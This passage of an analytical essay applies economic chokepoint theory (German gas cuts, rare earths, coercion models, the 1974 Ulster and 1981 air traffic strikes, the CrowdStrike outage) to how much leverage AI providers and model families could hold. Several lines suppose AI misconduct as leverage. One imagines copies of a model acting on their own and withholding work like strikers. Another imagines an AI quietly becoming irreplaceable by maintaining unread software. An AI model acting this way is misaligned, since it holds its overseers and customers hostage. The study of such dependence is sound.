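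*The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) shows that a small difference in the elasticity of substitution can greatly change the loss from a supply cut. In its example, the supply of an input with a 1% share falls by 20%. If nothing can replace the input, output also falls by 20%. With an elasticity of just 0.05 the loss is 2.7%, and with an elasticity of 1 it is 0.2%. Even if engineers were right that their glass furnaces could run only on gas, a country could still use less gas by importing glass.

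Russia began cutting gas supplies sharply in June 2022 and closed its main pipeline to Germany at the end of August. The German economy still grew by almost 2% in 2022, though it shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated. These figures don't measure the damage directly, because nobody knows how Germany would have done with Russian gas. But if the loss had been 12%, the economy would otherwise have been growing at around 12%, which is implausible.

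The collapse did not spread through supply chains as many had feared. Production fell by close to 20% in energy-intensive industries but only slightly in the rest of industry. Ammonia takes a lot of gas to make, so BASF made less of it at its main German site and brought it in from elsewhere, including its own plants in the United States. *Discussion of The Power of Substitution* (Hassan, 2023) concludes that the loss of gas may have been a major shock for BASF but not for the economy as a whole.

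Germany replaced most of the gas it lost from Russia. Between July 2022 and March 2023, the lost Russian supplies equalled 41% of its normal consumption, and extra gas from Norway and other suppliers equalled 33%. Germany put some gas into storage, and its consumption fell by about 20%. The country lost its largest gas supplier but could still buy from others, so its situation was closer to losing one large AI model family in a function than to losing the function.

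That difference matters a great deal in the formula Moll and colleagues use. With an elasticity of 0.05, a 20% shortage reduces output by 2.7%, but a 30% shortage would reduce it by 11% and a 50% shortage by 36%. The optimists were right partly because firms could use less gas and partly because other countries could sell Germany more. Without other suppliers, the same model with the same elasticity could have produced a forecast as severe as the ones its defenders ridiculed.

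Hassan stresses that the optimistic forecast also assumed firms and households would still have a reason to save gas, which made good policy essential. Germany mostly met this condition. It paid households and firms a sum based on their *past* consumption, so anyone who used less gas still saved the full market price of the gas they didn't use. A simple price cap would have weakened that incentive. If an AI service ran short, rivals would similarly have to let prices rise or find another way to give hospitals priority over people using it for entertainment.

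Moll and colleagues are judging a forecast that two of them helped make, so some scepticism is reasonable. They admit the original model left out an important effect, which is that expensive energy makes people spend less on other things and so reduces employment. They also estimate that mild weather explains less than 13% of the gas Germany saved in 2022. Their verdict seems fair, at least on whether the economy would collapse.

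How far the gas case applies to AI is less clear, because substitution gets easier with time and Germany had some time. The supply shrank over a summer, when households need little heating and the country could fill its storage tanks. Moll and colleagues calculate that the tanks would still have been about a quarter full at the end of the winter if all Russian gas had stopped on 1 April, so Germany perhaps did not need a longer warning. But card authorisations cannot be stored. If the payments family stopped at noon, shops would need a replacement immediately, and a higher price would not produce one by the evening. The gas case is a good reason to distrust predictions of collapse that ignore other suppliers and the following months, but it is much weaker evidence about the first few days.

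A supplier's leverage can also differ from the damage it can do. The German government kept buying Russian gas because it feared an economic catastrophe. Observers widely thought it also took a softer line on supporting Ukraine and on other sanctions, partly because Russia might retaliate by stopping the gas. Moll and colleagues conclude that Germany's leaders probably overestimated their dependence. If so, Russia had more leverage before it cut off the gas than the actual damage from losing it would justify.

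The overestimate arose because ministers wanted to know what would happen in practice and asked the companies that used the most gas. Those companies had bet heavily on Russian supplies and had good reason to describe them as irreplaceable. A government that wanted to know how much it depended on a model family would probably ask the departments and contractors that had built their work around it, and could get a similarly exaggerated answer. The provider would then have leverage until somebody tested whether the work could continue without it.

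## What turns a function into a chokepoint, and how much control does it take?

In the Foreign Affairs essay *How to Fight an Economic War*, Fishman (2026) proposes three tests for whether a country controls a chokepoint. The country, alone or with close allies, must hold nearly the whole market. Its targets must be unable to find substitutes in the short term. The country must also be able to hurt its targets a great deal without hurting itself much.

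He uses "nearly the whole market" to mean roughly 90%. Traders use the dollar in nearly 90% of foreign exchange transactions, Nvidia has more than 85% of the market for AI chips, and China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, which go into magnets for cars and missiles. American tariffs give less leverage because the United States buys only about 13% of the world's imports, so a country that lost the whole American market could still sell to nearly 90% of the world economy. In 2025, tariffs sharply reduced Brazil's and China's exports to the United States, but both countries set annual records for total exports.

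The broad family does 40% of all AI work, which is far too little to pass this test, but its share of a particular function might be enough.

### Masks and rare earths

Fishman concludes that medical masks were not a chokepoint, even though in January 2020 the United States imported about three quarters of its masks from China and its own factories met less than a tenth of demand. When China curbed exports, American shops ran out, and health authorities discouraged people from wearing masks so that doctors and nurses would have enough. But masks are easy to make. By the summer there were enough for state and local governments to require them, and within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks.

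Rare earths are different because new supply takes a lot of capital and time. A typical mining project takes nine years to start producing. The US Treasury secretary has suggested that the country could escape China's hold on the supply chain in two years, but even that is a long time to go without the magnets made from rare earths. When China restricted exports in April 2025, Ford had to close a car factory temporarily within weeks, and the US government agreed to reduce its tariffs in return for a suspension of the restrictions.

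Fishman's verdict on masks seems a little too simple, since the shortage came in the first months of a pandemic, when hospitals needed masks most. Whether a substitute arrives in time depends on how long users can wait.

At first sight, most AI functions look more like masks than rare earths, because rival models already exist and adding supply doesn't require a new mine. If an AI function is hard to replace, the reason will often be something other than the model, such as the access customers have given it or the time they need to trust another one.

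### Who gets hurt more

Canada shows why Fishman's test of relative pain matters. It sends more than 75% of its exports to the United States and can't quickly redirect its pipelines. But American refineries and power grids rely on Canadian supplies, and one economist estimated that a 25% tariff on Canada would cost each American household about $700. The US government exempted most Canadian goods, and by December 2025 its effective tariff on Canada was only 3.1%.

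China can use rare earths as leverage at a much lower cost. In 2024 it earned about $3.4 billion from exporting them and magnets made from them. Fishman cites a US Geological Survey estimate that losing 30% of the supply of just one of these elements, neodymium, would cost the United States more than $600 billion. The forecasts about German gas give some reason to doubt a figure like that, but even if it is a hundred times too high, the damage would still exceed China's entire revenue from these exports.

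A controller can also make threats with less harm to itself when it can choose whom they affect. In 2026 Iran attacked a small number of ships with cheap drones and missiles, and tankers carrying other Gulf states' oil stayed away from the Strait of Hormuz while those carrying Iranian oil sailed through. Analysts had assumed that Iran would not close the strait, because Iran exports its own oil through it. An AI provider can be even more precise, since it can close one customer's account and leave the rest open.

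### How leverage grows with control

Fishman's 90% is a rule of thumb. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, offer a way to calculate what different amounts of control are worth. They define a hegemon's power over a country as the loss its firms would suffer if the hegemon cut them off:

Power = log(profits with access) − log(profits without access)

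This is the gap between the inside and outside options. To estimate it, they ask how much more expensive an input becomes when some of its suppliers disappear. If the hegemon controls a fraction ω of what the target spends on a group of competing suppliers, losing access multiplies the target's cost by:

(1/(1 − ω))^(1/(σ − 1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between those suppliers, whereas θ, in the electricity and gas examples, measured how easily an economy could replace an input with other things. A bank might easily swap one code reviewer for another (high σ) but still be unable to do without code review (low θ).

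Clayton and colleagues set σ at 6 for goods and non-financial services and at 1.78 for finance. The price factor then rises as follows:

| Control share | Goods and other services (σ = 6) | Finance (σ = 1.78) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 50% | 1.15 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 1.38 | 7.9 |
| 90% | 1.58 | 19 |
| 95% | 1.82 | 47 |
| 99% | 2.51 | 366 |

Controlling half the market at σ = 1.78 raises the target's costs more than controlling 95% of it does at σ = 6. So there isn't a single percentage at which a supplier starts to control a chokepoint. The cost rises steeply near full control and is infinite at 100%, because the target has no supplier left in the group. It also rises steeply as σ falls towards 1, the limit at which production needs every supplier and even a tiny one can stop it.

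Using 2019 data, Clayton and colleagues find that finance is an important source of American power, while nearly all of China's power comes from manufacturing. The United States and its allies often control more than 80% or 90% of the foreign financial services that a country uses. China provides very little finance for an economy of its size, and its financial power is significant only in Singapore. The American result comes partly from the low σ they assign to finance. They call estimates of that number noisy, but report that finance stays important across the plausible range.

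Measuring a broad category can miss a chokepoint inside it. China's manufacturing exports include rare earths, which are hard to replace, but the exports look replaceable when a single elasticity of substitution (σ = 6) is used for all of them. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that their data could miss such inputs. Similarly, someone who measured an AI family's share of "software work" could miss that it reviews nearly all the code for electricity grids.

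Dominance can also make the alternatives worse. Each bank wants to join the payment system that most other banks use, so rival systems stay small and less useful. Having most banks on one system makes it efficient, but also gives power to whoever controls it. An AI model that checks payments for fraud might gain a similar advantage if seeing most of the world's payments helped it recognise new tricks. This seems less likely for translation, where a small company's model can be good even if hardly anyone uses it.

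### One dependent customer or a million

According to Clayton and colleagues, the American coalition would lose an enormous amount of power if its share of finance fell from 90% to 80%. They also think a rival with 10% of the market could protect a small or medium-sized country from much of the coalition's coercion. The price factor alone implies a smaller effect. If finance has no alternatives outside the group of foreign suppliers, a fall from 90% to 80% reduces the coalition's power from finance by 30%, which is a lot for a tenth of the market but leaves most of that power.

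Capacity is probably the better argument for the small rival. A provider with a tenth of the world's financial services is so large compared with one small country that it could perhaps meet all of that country's needs. Similarly, if the broad family's provider cut off one bank, even a minor rival might have enough computers to serve it. But if the provider cut off everybody, the rival would receive requests from millions of customers. The calculation assumes that the target is too small to affect prices, so it applies much better to a threat against one bank than to a general withdrawal.

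Because leverage rises steeply with control, a government that commands several providers can have more leverage than those providers have in total. Suppose three American model families each perform 30% of a function abroad. Each provider's control contributes ln(1/0.7), or 0.36, to its power, where ln is the natural logarithm. The US government could order all three to stop, so it controls 90% of the function, which contributes ln(1/0.1), or 2.3, to its power. That is more than six times the figure for any one provider and over twice the total for all three.

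Fishman suggests that American AI models could become the backbone of global business and give Washington another chokepoint. No single American model family would need close to a 90% share for that to happen. Competition between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would protect a foreign bank from any one of the companies, but much less from the US government, which has authority over all three.

### Comparing the two families

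The same theory gives a rough way to compare the broad family with the payments family. Let s be a function's share of a customer's spending, and F the part of that spending that goes to outside suppliers. The family receives a fraction c of this outside spending, and h measures how easily the customer can use its own staff or software instead. The function's contribution to power in Clayton and colleagues' formula is then proportional to:

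s × ln[1 − F + F × (1 − c)^((h − 1)/(σ − 1))] / (1 − h)

If the customer has no alternative of its own, F equals 1 and c is simply the family's control share. The logarithm becomes (h − 1)/(σ − 1) × ln(1 − c), the terms in h cancel, and a simple index remains:

L = s × ln(1/(1 − c)) / (σ − 1)

The index leaves out a factor because it is the same for both families. That factor equals 4 under the returns to scale that Clayton and colleagues assume.

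Now suppose that the broad family does 45% of general work, which makes up 90% of AI spending, while the payments family does 95% of a function that makes up 3%. Their shares of all AI work are therefore about 40% and just under 3%. Borrowing σ = 6 for the general work and σ = 1.78 for the payments gives these results:

| | Broad family | Payments family |
|---|---:|---:|
| Index L | 0.108 | 0.115 |
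| L after losing ten points of control | 0.078 | 0.073 |
| Reduction in L | 28% | 37% |
| Share of all AI work that moves to rivals | 9% | 0.3% |

The broad family does 14 times as much work as the payments family, but the two start with almost the same leverage. Much less work has to move to reduce the payments family's leverage. Taking ten points of control from it cuts its index by more than a third and moves only 0.3% of all AI work. A smaller reduction for the broad family requires moving thirty times as much. The first dollar of spending that leaves the payments family reduces leverage about 70 times as much as the first dollar that leaves the broad family.

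All of these inputs are assumptions, and the two elasticities come from trade between countries. If σ for the payments function is 3, the payments family's index falls to 0.045, less than half the broad family's. Raising σ from 1.78 to just 1.84 puts the broad family ahead. If both kinds of work had the same σ, the broad family would have six times as much leverage as the payments family. So we can't tell from this comparison which family is more dangerous without a good estimate of how easily customers can switch, which probably varies a lot between functions that look similar.

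A family's leverage also depends on what customers can do for themselves. Clayton and colleagues assume that a country's own products are poorer substitutes for foreign ones than foreign products are for each other, and set h at half of σ. On that assumption, if customers did a fifth of the payments function themselves, the payments family's index would fall from 0.115 to 0.096. That reduction is useful, but much smaller than the one from cutting the family's control by ten points.

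### Why a small bill can hide a strong position

According to the index, a function that accounts for little spending gives its supplier little leverage. Marshall's argument in *Principles of Economics* (1890) suggests otherwise. He imagined plasterers striking while builders still had everything else they needed for new houses, and asked when a shortage of one input would greatly raise its price.

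His first condition is that the input has no good substitute at a moderate price. It also helps the plasterers if buyers badly want houses, if plastering is only a small part of a house's cost, and if the other building workers will accept lower pay when there is less building.

Suppose a house normally sells for $290,000, of which $10,000 pays for plastering. During the plasterers' strike, builders finish fewer houses, and the price rises to $300,000. If everything else still costs $280,000, a builder can afford to pay the plasterers up to $20,000, twice as much as before. If idle bricklayers and carpenters then accept less, so that everything else costs $270,000, the limit rises to $30,000, three times the original price of plastering, although buyers pay only about 3% more for the house.

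A small share of the total cost strengthens a supplier's bargaining position because even a large price increase barely changes the price of the finished product. If plastering made up half the cost of a house, tripling its price would double the cost of the house, and most buyers would give up. Marshall recognised that the plasterers' power was limited, since people could use less plaster or find someone outside the trade to do a tolerable job.

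Another economist, Hicks, in *Distribution and Economic Progress*, checked the mathematics and found that the rule about small shares holds only under a condition. Let k be the input's share of total cost, η the elasticity of demand for the finished product, and θ the elasticity of substitution between this input and the others. If the other inputs are available at fixed prices, Hicks's formula for the elasticity of demand for the input reduces to:

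λ = kη + (1 − k)θ

A low λ means that customers keep buying when the price goes up, which gives the supplier leverage. Suppose firms can hardly replace an input (θ = 0.1), but consumers can fairly easily give up the product it goes into (η = 1.5). The supplier then has more leverage if the input is a small share of the product's costs. If the input makes up 2% of costs, λ is 0.13, so a 10% price rise reduces demand for it by about 1.3%. If it makes up 50% of costs, λ is 0.8 and demand falls by about 8%.

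With θ = 2 and η = 0.5, the order reverses. An input with a 2% share has a λ of 1.97, compared with 1.25 for one with a 50% share. Firms can easily do without the input, while consumers keep buying the product even if it costs more. As Hicks put it, it is "important to be unimportant" only if consumers can substitute more easily than the firms that make the product.

Peirson (1988), in *The Importance of Being Unimportant*, calls the later debate on this rule very confused. Chirinko and Mallick (2006), in *The Elasticity of Derived Demand, Factor Substitution and Product Demand*, found a mistake in Hicks's derivation. Correcting it creates exceptions to another of Marshall's rules, that demand is more elastic when substitutes are easier to find. But in the simple case above, where the other inputs have fixed prices, easier substitution always weakens the supplier.

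For AI, the result means that a low bill is poor evidence of low dependence. Suppose a retailer with costs of $100 million a year pays $100,000 for card authorisation. If the payments family's provider tripled its price, the retailer's costs would rise by only 0.2%, and it would probably complain but pay. If a software company spent 30% of its budget on the broad family's models, tripling the price would add 60% to its costs, so it would have to find another model or close. The payments provider can raise its price by a larger percentage, but tripling it brings in only $200,000 more from each retailer. The provider might gain much more by demanding something other than money, because the limit would then be what the retailer would lose without card payments.

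The index partly misses this because it sets θ between different functions to exactly 1. Clayton and colleagues also give a more general formula that allows other values. If θ is 0.5, the payments family's index almost triples to 0.32, while the broad family's stays at 0.108. A low θ means that firms find an input hard to do without, which is the condition Hicks identified, and Baqaee and Farhi's work on large shocks suggests the same. The index still depends heavily on σ. If rivals could replace the payments family more easily, with σ at 3, its index would be only 0.066 even with θ at 0.5.

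### How many days it takes to replace

All of these estimates let customers rearrange their business fully before anyone counts the loss. Clayton and colleagues describe the result as a medium-run measure and leave the time needed to build alternatives for later research. A rough way to include replacement time is:

total damage ≈ loss per day × days to replace

The total loss from losing an AI model depends on how long it takes to replace as well as on the daily loss. Suppose losing an AI translation service costs a company $1 million a day and the company can switch in three days, for a total of $3 million. Losing a model that approves payments costs it only $200,000 a day, because staff can approve the largest payments by hand, but if replacing that model takes ninety days, the total is $18 million. A ranking by daily loss would put the translation service first, even though losing the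 payments model costs six times as much overall.

Whether replacing a model takes three days or ninety depends largely on what the old model was allowed to do. A translation app sends text to a model and gets text back. To switch models, its developers may only need to send the text to a new address, adjust their instructions and check a few hundred translations. Even this can be expensive, as OpenAI's customers found when the company changed its endpoints, but the new model doesn't need access to anything but the text.

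A model that approves payments has credentials to access the bank's systems and authority to make decisions that the bank acts on. Before giving these to another model, the bank has to decide what the new model may see and how much money it may release without a person's approval. The bank would want to test it on past payments, then run it alongside the existing process without letting it decide anything. A regulator may also have to agree. Even if the new model were just as capable from the first day, the bank wouldn't know which honest customers it would wrongly turn away.

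In an emergency the bank might skip most of this and install the rival within a week. That would shorten the outage but leave the bank relying on a model it had barely checked. Accepting some fraud for a few weeks might be safer, much as Marshall's builders could manage with less plaster.

The loss per day will also change. It may fall as staff find ways around the problem, or rise as stocks run out and overtired people make mistakes. Multiplying the two numbers is accurate enough to tell a nuisance from a disaster, but not to compare two functions with similar totals.

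A standby can greatly reduce replacement time even if it does hardly any work. China's payment system for its own currency, CIPS, is much smaller than the Western network SWIFT, but it links about 1,700 institutions in more than 120 countries. Fishman describes it as a kind of insurance policy that China could expand quickly if the United States cut it off from the dollar. If a rival took over just 1% of the payments function, control shares would barely change, and the payments family's index would fall by about 6%. But if the rival used that 1% to keep its credentials and approvals in order, a bank might switch in five days instead of ninety, cutting its total loss from $18 million to $1 million.

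### Using a chokepoint gives people a reason to avoid it

Replacement times can shrink once targets see a threat and start looking for alternatives. About 17% of the region's crude bypassed the Strait of Hormuz even before the war, so Fishman overstated the case when he wrote in the spring of 2026 that oil had no other route. According to Froman, in *America is risking its biggest asset*, the figure has since risen to about 40%, and Saudi Arabia and other states are adding pipelines and ports. He concludes that Iran may be wasting its leverage by using it. Iran still got a lot from the strait in the meantime, as reopening it became the main subject of Iran's negotiations with the United States.

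Farrell (2026), in *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*, objects that governments focus too much on their own leverage and too little on what happens when every country builds it up. One country's attempt to protect itself looks like a threat to others, who respond in kind, and all of them end up less safe. This is a good reason not to collect chokepoints, though Fishman's tests could still identify them correctly.

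Farrell's example is ASML, the only company that can build the machines for making the most advanced computer chips. ASML clearly meets the near-monopoly condition, but the United States has pressured Europe to stop it from selling those machines to China. China may retaliate against further restrictions by withholding rare earths. If an AI provider became the only supplier of an important function, governments could likewise try to direct it, leaving it with less freedom than an ordinary company.

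In Clayton and colleagues' model, countries that expect coercion build their own alternatives, so a hegemon can keep more customers, and more leverage over them, by credibly limiting its demands. An AI provider has a similar reason to guarantee that it won't suddenly cut customers off. But customers would be unwise to rely too heavily on that guarantee, because a government may be able to override it, as the US order to Anthropic in June 2026 suggests.

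## What have strikes, outages and a model withdrawal shown?

The comparison between the broad family and the payments family depends on guessed elasticities. Real interruptions provide a useful check by showing how people coped when something they relied on stopped. Strikes are the closest historical parallel to an AI withdrawal, although striking would be harder for copies of a model than for people. More recent evidence comes from a failed software update, the suspension of two AI models, and a dispute between an AI provider and the Pentagon.

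| Case | Share of the whole | Function held | Fallback | Replacement time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulster strike, 1974 | Small part of the workforce | Most electricity generation | Soldiers and non-strikers, neither usable in practice | Longer than the two-week strike | Regional government fell |
| US controllers' strike, 1981 | 11,400 people, when airlines employed 340,000 | Two thirds of air traffic control staff | Supervisors, non-strikers, military controllers and fewer flights | Days for most traffic, years for full staffing | Strikers lost their jobs |
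| CrowdStrike failure, 2024 | Under 1% of Windows devices | Security software that could stop a computer from starting | Unaffected computers, paper and staff | Hours to more than a week | About $5.4 billion in losses for the largest US companies alone |
| Fable 5 suspension, 2026 | Unknown, after three days on the market | No critical function known | Older Claude models and rivals | Probably minutes for simple uses | Back after 19 days, with little documented harm |
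| Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026 | Unknown | Some military work | Rival models | Officials allowed six months | Government ordered a switch and Anthropic challenged it |

### Northern Ireland's power workers

In January 1974 Northern Ireland got a new government, the Executive, in which Protestant and Catholic parties shared power. Many Protestants objected, especially to a planned Council of Ireland that would give the Republic of Ireland a say in the region's affairs. A tiny new group, the Ulster Workers' Council (UWC), threatened a general strike to bring the Executive down. *Fourteen May Days* (Anderson, 1994) describes a meeting of about a dozen people four days before the strike. They sent three of the group to the BBC to warn of shortages, but the journalists refused to listen.

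On the first morning, 15 May, an overwhelming majority of the region's workers went to work, so anyone judging the strike by the share who had joined would have expected it to fail. But by lunchtime power workers had cut the electricity supply to 60%, which Anderson calls the UWC's only success.

The power workers could exert a lot of pressure without cutting everyone off. The day before the strike, a politician who opposed the Executive told the regional assembly that Northern Ireland was using about 725 megawatts, less than a third of it in industry. He expected the strikers to cut supply to about 400 megawatts at first. He argued that the minister of commerce would then have to decide who got the remaining power, so any hardship in hospitals would be the minister's fault. The argument was convoluted, but Anderson reports that by the end of the strike a large proportion of Protestants blamed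 the Executive for the damage.

Electricity generation fell to about a third of normal by 20 May, according to the chronology in Melaugh's *Ulster Workers' Council Strike*. Petrol pumps stopped working for much of each day, and farmers had to dump milk that nobody had collected or processed.

The government had no usable fallback. On 18 May ministers learned that the army could not run the power stations on its own. Britain had military technicians elsewhere, but the defence ministry needed seven days' notice because the right people were hard to assemble, as Aveyard (2015) notes in *'We couldn't do a Prague'*. At Coolkeeragh, a power station near Derry, about 40% of the staff were still reporting for work. Phoenix, in *Debate raged on how to handle strikers*, reports that the minister of commerce had heard that if the government let them work, the strikers would completely close Ballylumford,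 a power station in a strongly Protestant area.

The strikers therefore gained by leaving some of the power on, because they could still cut it to punish the government for trying to replace them. Harold Wilson, the British prime minister, worried about this when ministers asked him to seize fuel supplies. Bardon's *Power-sharing executive dealt a fatal blow after just three days* reports that he compared the situation to a card game in which the strikers might answer each of the government's trumps with a higher one. An AI provider could similarly threaten to slow its service to any customer that began to test a rival.

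On 27 May soldiers took over 21 petrol stations. The UWC replied that the army would now have to supply all essential goods, including bread and milk, and that Ballylumford would close at midnight. The head of the Executive wanted to negotiate, but the British government refused to meet the strikers. He resigned the next day, and the Executive collapsed.

A few power workers had a lot of help in bringing down the government. Armed loyalist groups blocked roads, closed the port of Larne and frightened people away from work. Historians can't easily separate the effect of this intimidation from that of the power cuts. The Irish News, in *Authorities fatally underestimated strength of Ulster Workers Council strike*, lists the Sirocco engineering works among factories that closed for lack of power, but Anderson describes a UWC organiser walking through the same factory in sunglasses and shaking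 his fist, after which large numbers of workers left. Perhaps both accounts are partly right.

Melaugh thinks the most important reason for the strike's success was that Protestants had felt increasingly alienated for years, so many supported or at least tolerated it. He ranks support in key industries such as power and fuel after that, and also blames the British government's shambolic response. Even some organisers doubted that electricity would be enough. Murray thought oil mattered more, while Billy Kelly, a power worker, had considered using electricity alone.

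### The same power station three years later

In May 1977 loyalists tried the same strategy, this time to demand majority rule and a tougher security policy. Ballylumford supplied about two thirds of Northern Ireland's electricity, according to Lynn's *United Unionist Action Council (UUAC) Strike (1977)*. Its workers refused to shut it down, and said they would stay at work as long as other workers ignored the strike. The organisers gave up after less than two weeks.

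The strike had caused serious disruption elsewhere. Phoenix, in *Determined planning to defeat Paisley*, reports that early in the strike only about 5% of the normal amount of fuel was leaving the depots. The government's emergency oil plan could deliver just a quarter of the usual petrol. But the government was much more willing to act than in 1974, and a military adviser had recommended seizing refineries and other key installations. Officials thought the strike had failed mainly because it had no single clear aim that could unite Protestants, but they also cited fear of unemployment and the government's united response.

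The comparison is imperfect because so much had changed, but it counts against explaining 1974 by the importance of electricity alone. Electricity was just as important in 1977, yet the workers who controlled it would not use that control without wider support, so the number of people who joined the strike mattered.

That part may not apply to AI. A provider needs the cooperation of a few engineers to switch off a model, not thousands of sympathetic workers in other industries, and a government may be able to compel that cooperation. The 1977 strike is more relevant to a model acting on its own, whose copies might likewise refuse to take part unless they expected others to join.

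### Replacing 11,400 air traffic controllers

On 3 August 1981 about 11,400 of the 17,272 people in the US air traffic control workforce went on strike, according to the NTSB's official investigation, *Air Traffic Control System*. They demanded better pay and conditions, including a raise of $10,000 a year. Air traffic control looked like an excellent chokepoint because airlines carried about 800,000 passengers and 10,000 tons of cargo a day and couldn't fly safely without somebody to keep the aircraft apart.

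The air traffic controllers' strike initially grounded about 35% of daily commercial flights, according to a US Department of Transportation piece on the strike's 30th anniversary. Within four hours, President Reagan told the controllers to return within 48 hours or lose their jobs permanently. Time reported in *Turbulence in the Tower* that the share of flights operating as scheduled rose from 65% on Monday to 83% on Thursday. The NTSB found that the system could handle between 75% and 83% of the airline traffic scheduled before the strike. The government dismissed more than 11,000 controllers, and the union got nothing it had asked for.

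*More Than a Labor Dispute* (Butterworth, Schultz and Schultz, 2005) reports that the fallback consisted of about 3,000 supervisors, 2,000 controllers who had not joined the strike and 900 military controllers. These roughly 5,900 people, about a third of the number in the workforce before the strike, kept around four fifths of the traffic moving.

They could do this partly because the government had reduced and rearranged the work. Time's *The Skies Grow Friendlier* describes a computer-plotted plan for doing so. An earlier head of the aviation authority had drawn it up after learning, more than a year ahead, that a strike was likely. Each airline at a major airport had to cut its flights by a set percentage. Spreading the remaining flights more evenly removed busy periods that would have needed many more controllers.

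An earlier protest suggests that the plan mattered a lot. In 1970 more than 2,000 controllers called in sick and nearly brought commercial air traffic to a halt, according to the ABA Journal's *August 5, 1981*. More than five times as many stopped work in 1981, with much less effect. The 1970 protest gave the controllers leverage for a while, but it also warned the government that they might use it again, and the government used the intervening years to prepare.

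The controllers were still valuable. American air transport had revenue of about $30 billion a year, or $82 million a day. If revenue fell in proportion to capacity, the loss was roughly $14 million to $20 million a day, and training new controllers took years. The government could accept this cost, and it probably also worried that giving in would encourage other public workers to strike. Most of the service was therefore replaced in a few days, but the rest took several years. A customer that loses an AI model might similarly get 80% of the work done within days and need a year to recover the rest. The time needed to replace most of the work usually matters more for leverage than the time needed to replace all of it.

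Comparing the two strikes suggests that the share of a function someone controls is, by itself, a poor guide to their leverage. The air traffic strikers made up two thirds of the controllers, and Ballylumford later produced two thirds of Northern Ireland's electricity. Both shares are below the near-monopoly in Fishman's test. Losing two thirds of the controllers reduced air traffic by about a fifth, while Northern Ireland lost about two thirds of its electricity within a week. The American government had other people who knew the job, and it could cancel the least urgent flights. In Belfast, the only people who could have helped were too few, too far away or under threat.

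The British government could perhaps have held out if it had prepared as carefully as the American one. Its readiness in 1977 supports this a little, though the power workers never fully tested it. A government should therefore pay at least as much attention to its own preparations as to an AI provider's market share.

### Speed and breadth inside companies

Two strikes can't tell us how much each factor matters in general. In the 1970s a group of researchers tried to measure something similar across the departments of ordinary companies. In *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power*, Hickson and colleagues (1971) argued that a department gains power by dealing with problems that other departments depend on it to solve. They proposed four conditions:

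- **Coping with uncertainty** is how well the department protects the others from events they can't predict, such as a sudden fall in orders.
- **Non-substitutability** is how hard it would be for someone else to do its work.
- **Pervasiveness** is how many other departments its work connects with.
- **Immediacy** is how quickly and severely the company's final output would suffer if the department stopped.

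A brewery's accountants deal with every other department, but the brewery could go on selling beer for weeks without them. If the people who fill the bottles stop, sales suffer within days. The accountants' pervasiveness, or reach across departments, is a little like a model family's presence across many kinds of work, but immediacy, or how quickly a stoppage does harm, is closer to what makes a function a chokepoint.

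The theory drew on the sociologist Michel Crozier's earlier study of French tobacco factories. Almost everything in these factories was predictable except machine breakdowns, which only the maintenance workers knew how to fix. This gave them surprising power for people so low in the official hierarchy. They protected it by keeping their knowledge to themselves, and the machines' blueprints and repair instructions had disappeared from the factories. An AI model could end up in a similar position, without anyone planning it, if a company let it maintain software that no employee had read for years.

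Hinings and colleagues (1974) tested the theory in *Structural Conditions of Intraorganizational Power*, a study of the engineering, marketing, production and accounting departments of seven manufacturing firms in the United States and Canada (28 departments in all). Using interviews and questionnaires, they measured the four conditions and compared them with each department's influence over the firm's decisions. Coping with uncertainty was most closely related to power, followed by immediacy, non-substitutability and pervasiveness.

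So how quickly a department's stopping would halt the rest mattered more than how many departments it dealt with. This favours the chokepoint answer, but not by much, because the study covered only twenty-eight departments of four kinds. If production departments, for example, tended to be both powerful and quick to halt everything else, it would be hard to tell whether the speed was what made them powerful. The study also relied largely on what managers said about influence, and managers might assume that an urgent department is a powerful one.

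The result for uncertainty is harder to fit into either answer. It suggests that an AI model that handles unusual events, such as a new kind of cyberattack, may give its provider more leverage than one that does an equally essential but predictable job. Someone can write down the rules for a predictable job and give them to another model, but preparing a fallback for problems nobody has seen yet is much harder.

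### A bad update to 8.5 million computers

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, its software for detecting attacks on business computers. The update crashed Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but by then airlines were cancelling flights, hospitals were postponing treatment and some television channels had gone off the air. Microsoft counted 8.5 million affected machines, under 1% of all Windows devices.

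The best-known estimate of the damage came from the insurance company Parametrix, which used a model rather than audited accounts. It put the direct losses of the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. About a quarter of these companies were disrupted, and total losses were largest in healthcare and banking. Dividing the estimate by all 8.5 million machines gives about $635 each, but the true average was presumably higher because many of the machines belonged to smaller companies, foreign companies and public bodies whose losses the estimate leaves out.

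Microsoft said the effect was large because many of CrowdStrike's customers ran critical services. A random 1% of Windows devices would have included many home computers, whose loss would have caused more annoyance than economic damage. CrowdStrike sold mostly to organisations, including more than half of the 500 largest US companies, so its share of all devices greatly understated its share of important devices.

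Falcon also had unusual access to the computer because it ran in the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system. It ran there so that it could catch attackers who had already taken over much of the machine. If an ordinary program fails, Windows closes it and carries on, but when Falcon's component tried to read memory that it shouldn't have, Windows itself crashed. An AI agent with permission to change a company's systems could be in a similar position, even if the company used it for only a few minutes a day.

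Repairs were slow because a computer that crashed each time it started often couldn't download a correction, let alone a rival's program. Technicians had to reach many machines one at a time, start them in a special mode and delete the faulty file. Several other companies sold comparable security software, and before the failure a customer could have switched to one of them over a few months, but that option was almost no help on the morning of the failure.

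Recovery times also varied between customers. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and estimated its losses at $500 million, while other large US airlines recovered sooner. Delta had trouble restarting the system that matched crews with flights, and the backlog grew while that system was down. The same faulty file from the same supplier could therefore cause different amounts of damage, depending on what a customer had connected to the affected machines and how well it could restart them.

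Nobody used the failure to demand anything, so it is evidence about damage rather than bargaining. Still, it suggests that CrowdStrike's customers would have been vulnerable to a credible threat. They also remained fairly dependent on the company, which later reported keeping about 97% of its subscription revenue from existing customers. Perhaps they judged that a repeat was unlikely, or that changing supplier would be worse. Either way, a supplier can keep its position after people have seen how much harm it can do.

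The CrowdStrike failure is strong evidence against using a supplier's share of all devices to predict the damage from an outage, but weaker evidence against considering share at all, because CrowdStrike had a substantial share among large companies. If its customers had been spread across ten suppliers that didn't share the faulty file, one bad update would have disrupted far fewer of them at once.

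### Nineteen days without Fable 5

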